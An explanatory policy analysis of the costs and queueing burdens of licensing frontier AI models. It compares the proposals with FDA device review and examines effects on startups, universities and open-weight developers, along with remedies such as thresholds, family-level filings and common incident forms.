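None of the three federal bills seems to have a published cost estimate yet. Audits would be the hardest part to price because, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, no standardized external audits exist. At The Future Society's daily rate, a licensed verifier that kept three experts at a company for 250 days a year would spend roughly $2.25 million on them. The FRONTIER Act would require continuing assessment only of companies with more than $5 billion in revenue, so this would be less than 0.05% of their revenue. Waiting three months for a verifier's decision might be a greater burden for them.

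### How many reviews are open at once

The regulator's workload depends on how often companies release models and how long each review takes:

reviews open at once = releases per day × days per review.

If Larkspur releases four models in 49 days and each review takes 30 days, it has about 2.4 reviews open on average (4 ÷ 49 × 30 ≈ 2.4). Five companies releasing at the same pace have about 12.2 open in total.

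Some proposals assumed a much slower pace. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) expected only a few companies to be capable of frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year. If five companies each filed twice a year, the regulator would have fewer than one review open on average. But one training run can lead to several releases, such as a smaller version, a version for programmers and an update two months later. A law that requires a filing for each release therefore creates far more work than one that requires a filing for each training run.

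The next table shows the effect of changing the number of testers. Each team takes 30 days to review a model and reviews one at a time, and the five companies file 149 models a year.

| Teams | Reviews they can finish in a year | Average wait before a review starts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 122 | Keeps growing, to about 82 days after a year |
| 13 | 158 | About two weeks |
| 16 | 195 | About one day |

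With ten teams, the backlog grows by 27 models a year. A company that files at the end of the first year waits 82 days for a team and another 30 for the review. If the law treats a missed deadline as approval, the wait disappears, but companies release about 27 models a year without a review. The teams could also keep up by cutting each review from 30 days to 24, but the public would probably never learn what they skipped.

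Thirteen teams have enough capacity on average, but models still wait because filings arrive unevenly. The two-week figure assumes filings arrive at random. Competitors often release models within days of each other, which would make the queues longer. Adding three more teams would nearly eliminate the wait, although some teams would then be idle much of the time. If a legislature cut the idle teams to save money, the queue would return.

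Few companies would sustain a pace of four releases in 49 days for a whole year, and a license limited to the most capable models would cover fewer of those releases. With 36 filings a year, the regulator would have about three reviews open at once. How the rules define a new model can therefore affect the regulator's budget more than the number of companies does.

### The light and heavy routes for medical devices

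The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) deals with a similar problem through two main routes to market for medical devices. Under premarket notification, known as 510(k), a company has to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. Under premarket approval, or PMA, it has to show that the device itself is safe and effective, usually with clinical trials.

FDA's *Medical Device User Fee Amendments (MDUFA)* lists the official fees for the year that began on October 1, 2026. According to Lachman Consultants' *FDA Announces FY2027 MDUFA Fees* (2026), a business qualifies for the lower rates if it and its affiliates have gross receipts under $100 million, and it may pay nothing for its first premarket application if those receipts are under $30 million. MedTech Dive reported both the review goals, which come from a draft agreement with the industry for 2028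 to 2032, and the actual review times, which come from analysts at the investment firm BTIG. The number of authorizations is from Emergo by UL's *US FDA Issues 2025 Annual Report Medical Device Regulatory Activities*.

| | Premarket notification (510(k)) | Premarket approval (PMA) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard fee | $28,653 | $636,732 |
| Small-business fee | $7,163 | $159,183 |
| Goal for a decision | 128 days, falling to 112 | 285 days |
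| Average time, first half of 2026 | About 156 days | About 599 days |
| Authorized in 2025 | 3,238 | 41, plus 2,210 supplements to earlier approvals |

Most companies also pay $13,785 a year to register each establishment.

The heavy route costs 22 times as much in fees and takes nearly four times as long. A few outliers raised the average to 599 days, and the average for 2025 was about 402 days. The FDA's device center nevertheless reported in *CDRH Annual Report 2025* that it met its review times for that year. One likely reason is that some of the agency's measures exclude the days it spends waiting for a company to answer questions. An AI licensing law should specify whether the clock stops during these waits, because a 30-day review with two long pauses can easily take 90 days.

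Three features of the system seem worth copying. The light route handles 79 new devices for every one on the heavy route, so the FDA can concentrate on the devices it knows least about. An AI regulator could similarly compare a minor update of Heron with the version it had already reviewed. The FDA has also accredited outside organizations to do the primary review of some 510(k) applications, under a program Congress created in 1997. A company that uses one pays the FDA no application fee, though it presumably pays the reviewer. Finally, applicants pay for much of the work. RAPS's *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates* puts the base revenue from device fees at $418 million, about 28 times the budget of CAISI, the US government's testing body for AI.

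However, fees don't guarantee staff. *Device firms back latest MDUFA deal, while patients want more postmarket safety*, a news story reposted by the Cancer Prevention and Treatment Fund, notes that the Trump administration cut thousands of FDA workers. The new agreement also drops the current one's hiring targets.

The comparison with the FDA fails partly because the FDA collects fees from thousands of companies, whereas an AI regulator might have five large payers. If the regulator needed $100 million a year, each company would pay $20 million. They could afford that, but the regulator would lose a fifth of its budget if one of them stopped filing, which would make it less independent of the companies it regulates. Congress could avoid this by setting the regulator's budget itself and sending the fees to the Treasury.

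The FDA's times are also much too long for AI. After 156 days, Heron might no longer be near the frontier, and its competitors might have released something stronger.

Equivalence is also harder to establish for language models than for medical devices such as hip implants. A new implant has a stated use and mostly the same parts as the old one, whereas two language models can get the same scores on every test and still differ in an ability nobody tested. As with open releases, a regulator would need to compare each update with a fixed baseline as well as with the previous version.

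### Small firms, universities and open-weight developers

A fixed cost takes a larger share of a small budget. The Future Society estimates that the €360,000 for documentation and quality management is 0.59% of the investment in a model trained with 10^24 operations, but only 0.02% for one trained with 10^26. Small firms may also pay more for the same work. Rinehart points out that California's official estimate for a privacy rule assumed that employees would do the 120 hours of work at an average of $56.40 an hour, for a total of $6,768. A small business would often have to hire a consultant at around $148 an hour, which would raise the total to $17,760.

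The burden is most uneven just above a threshold. The law firm Quinn Emanuel describes significantly rising compliance costs for models that are above the EU's compute threshold but far smaller than the best-known ones. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, made a similar complaint in October 2026 about Anthropic's draft bill, which he said treats models above 10^25 operations as frontier models. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he predicted that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley."

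Sacks has a point if the compute threshold never changes, because computing gets cheaper every year and more companies can afford to cross it. California's S.B. 1047 avoided this problem by also requiring that a model cost more than $100 million to train. A dollar threshold, adjusted for inflation, exempts most startups however cheap computing becomes.

Universities mostly fall outside the American laws because they can't afford a training run of 10^26 operations. The revenue condition alone wouldn't exclude a large research university with a hospital, which can easily take in more than $500 million a year. The version of New York's RAISE Act that Governor Hochul approved in December 2025 also exempted accredited colleges and universities engaged in academic research, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025).

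The EU's lowest tier covers smaller models. CSIS puts the threshold for the tier's basic duties at 10^23 operations. A model with 7 billion parameters passes that after training on about 2.4 trillion tokens, an ordinary training run for an academic project with a good grant. The exemption for open models removes some paperwork, but a university that put such a model on the EU market would still need a copyright policy and a summary of the training data.

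Developers of open-weight models can face the largest testing bill with the least income to pay it. They need to test altered versions as well as the original, and they earn nothing when somebody else runs the model. Larkspur could pay for the tests from its API sales, but a nonprofit that only publishes weights would have to ask its donors. The nonprofit does avoid some later costs, because it doesn't keep logs, run a misuse team or rehearse a shutdown. Its burden comes almost entirely before release, when it has no revenue. A government that wants independent open models could test them at no charge to the developer.

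ITIF's *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule* (2024) argues that open-source contributors aren't equipped to track and report ownership and security measures, since many work informally or across borders. This seems a weak objection to that rule, because the bureau expected it to apply to at most 15 companies, all with ample resources. It would be a strong objection to a rule that required everyone who fine-tunes an open model to file.

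### Does licensing protect incumbents?

A company that can spend $100 million on training can afford another million or two for compliance. So if a licensing law covers only frontier models, the cost of paperwork is weak support for the critics' frequent claim that licensing protects large companies from competition.

The evidence of burden is better for laws that apply to everyone. O'Keefe and Frazier cite a working paper that found the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, led about a third of the apps on Google Play to leave. Many of those apps came from tiny developers, who would never need a license required only for models above 10^26 operations. A license for every general-purpose model might have a similar effect to the GDPR's.

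Delay is a more plausible way for licensing to protect incumbents. Suppose a startup spends $20 million a month and has only one model to sell. A 90-day wait costs it $60 million before its first sale, and its investors may give up. An established competitor can sell last year's model during the same 90 days. It probably also knows the testers, has been through the process before and can predict their questions.

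The White House's framework for reviewing models before release has added to the suspicion that government oversight favors the largest developers. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that the administration showed the framework only to selected technology companies and generally left out smaller and open-source developers. More than 25 organizations from the left and the right asked the White House to publish it, arguing that secrecy entrenches the biggest laboratories.

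A company that has read the rules can prepare for them, but how much this advantage matters is less clear. The framework reportedly exempts open models and concentrates on the top American products, so most of the companies that haven't seen it may not need a review for now. The secrecy mainly hurts a smaller company that is about to build a strong hosted model and can't find out whether it will be covered. This is also more an argument against secret rules than against licensing, since the government could remove the advantage by publishing the framework without any sensitive test questions.

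Large companies' conduct is mixed evidence on whether they expect heavy rules to protect them from newcomers. OpenAI called for licensing in 2023, but CSIS describes fierce opposition to the outside audits in New York's original bill and industry objections to outside evaluations in the EU's code of practice. Companies that expected protection would probably have fought less, but they may simply dislike costs, even those that would hurt a newcomer more.

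A regulator could settle part of this argument by publishing review times by company size, with first-time applicants listed separately. If first-time applicants waited twice as long as others for models of similar capability, the critics would have a strong case.

### Ways to reduce the burden

| Remedy | What it saves | What the regulator may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Size threshold | Every cost, for companies below it | A dangerous model from a small developer |
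| One filing for several regulators | Repeated forms and deadlines | Little, if each regulator can ask follow-up questions |
| Reuse of documents | Rewriting the same safety framework | Details that a general document leaves out |
| Family-level entries | Most filings and reviews for minor versions | Important differences between versions |
| Deadlines for the regulator | Open-ended delay | Problems in models that it didn't finish testing |
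| Exemptions | Every cost, for the exempt group | Risks from that group, especially if it publishes weights |

Family-level entries would save the regulator the most time. Suppose only one of every four releases is a new model and the other three are variants that need a five-day check. The five companies in the earlier example would then have 4.6 reviews open at once instead of 12.2. A company might describe a much stronger model as a variant, so the regulator could require the same short set of tests for every version and pick a few variants at random for a full review. A release that publishes the weights should never count as a variant.

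Size thresholds cost little to administer and spare the companies least able to pay for compliance. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) calls thresholds a standard way to decide who must comply, but notes that their design for AI is still at an early stage. The exact number greatly affects how many models are covered. CSIS cites Epoch AI's count from May 2026 of three models trained with more than 10^26 operations and around 15 with between 10^25 and 10^26. Lowering the American threshold of 10^26 to the EU's 10^25 would therefore cover about six times as many of the models counted, and the real totals are probably higher because developers often keep their compute secret. A short registration for medium-sized developers would let regulators keep track of them without imposing the cost of a license.

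Companies can already reuse documents between some jurisdictions. New York and California require nearly the same safety framework, as Davis Polk notes, so one document can largely serve both. The EU's code of practice covers much of the same ground. *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act* cites EU officials as saying that companies that follow the code will find compliance simpler and may have lower administrative costs. Reusing documents saves a lot of legal work and loses almost nothing, provided that someone checks whether the framework fits the model.

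The remaining differences are in details such as registration, reporting deadlines and penalties, as Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) shows. If a serious cybersecurity breach counted as an incident everywhere, Larkspur would normally have to report it within 72 hours in New York, five days under the EU's code and 15 days in California. CSIS also finds that companies must generally keep records for five years after the end of a model's life under the American laws and ten years in the EU.

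A common form would let Larkspur send one report within 72 hours and add to it later. Regulators with longer deadlines would hear sooner, and none would lose anything. The company would have to report before it fully understood the incident, so the form should allow it to mark facts as provisional. According to Ripon Advance, the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act wanted a single federal standard to avoid a patchwork of state rules. Such a standard would save more work than a common form, but it would leave states without their own source of information if the federal office were slow or short of staff.

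Deadlines for the regulator protect companies from open-ended delay, but they don't add testing staff. In the earlier example, a regulator with ten teams would still leave 27 reviews unfinished each year, even under a strict deadline. Legislators should set the deadline and the budget together, perhaps with a fee that rises automatically with the number of filings.

Exemptions are the bluntest way to reduce compliance costs, because the regulator also loses the information that the requirements would have provided. An exemption for a university makes sense while a model stays in the laboratory. It should end if the university publishes the weights of a very capable model, because the public then faces the same risk as if a company had published them. A free government test would remove most of the cost to developers and still give the regulator the information.

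AI could also do much of the paperwork. O'Keefe and Frazier expect future systems to run tests, compile transparency reports, watch for incidents and correspond with regulators. They propose that a law take effect only once AI can largely automate compliance, which would help startups that can't afford a compliance department. Waiting makes more sense for paperwork than for safety tests, since a dangerous model may appear before the automated tools are ready. Somebody would also have to decide when compliance has become cheap enough, and companies would have a reason to say it hasn't.

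Filings that are easy to produce might create a new problem for the regulator. If Larkspur can produce a 900-page report in an hour, officials will get many 900-page reports. O'Keefe and Frazier accept that regulators will need to automate their own work too. An agency that did so should limit the length of filings and have people check a sample of them against the company's logs. It should also be wary if the model under review wrote its own safety report.
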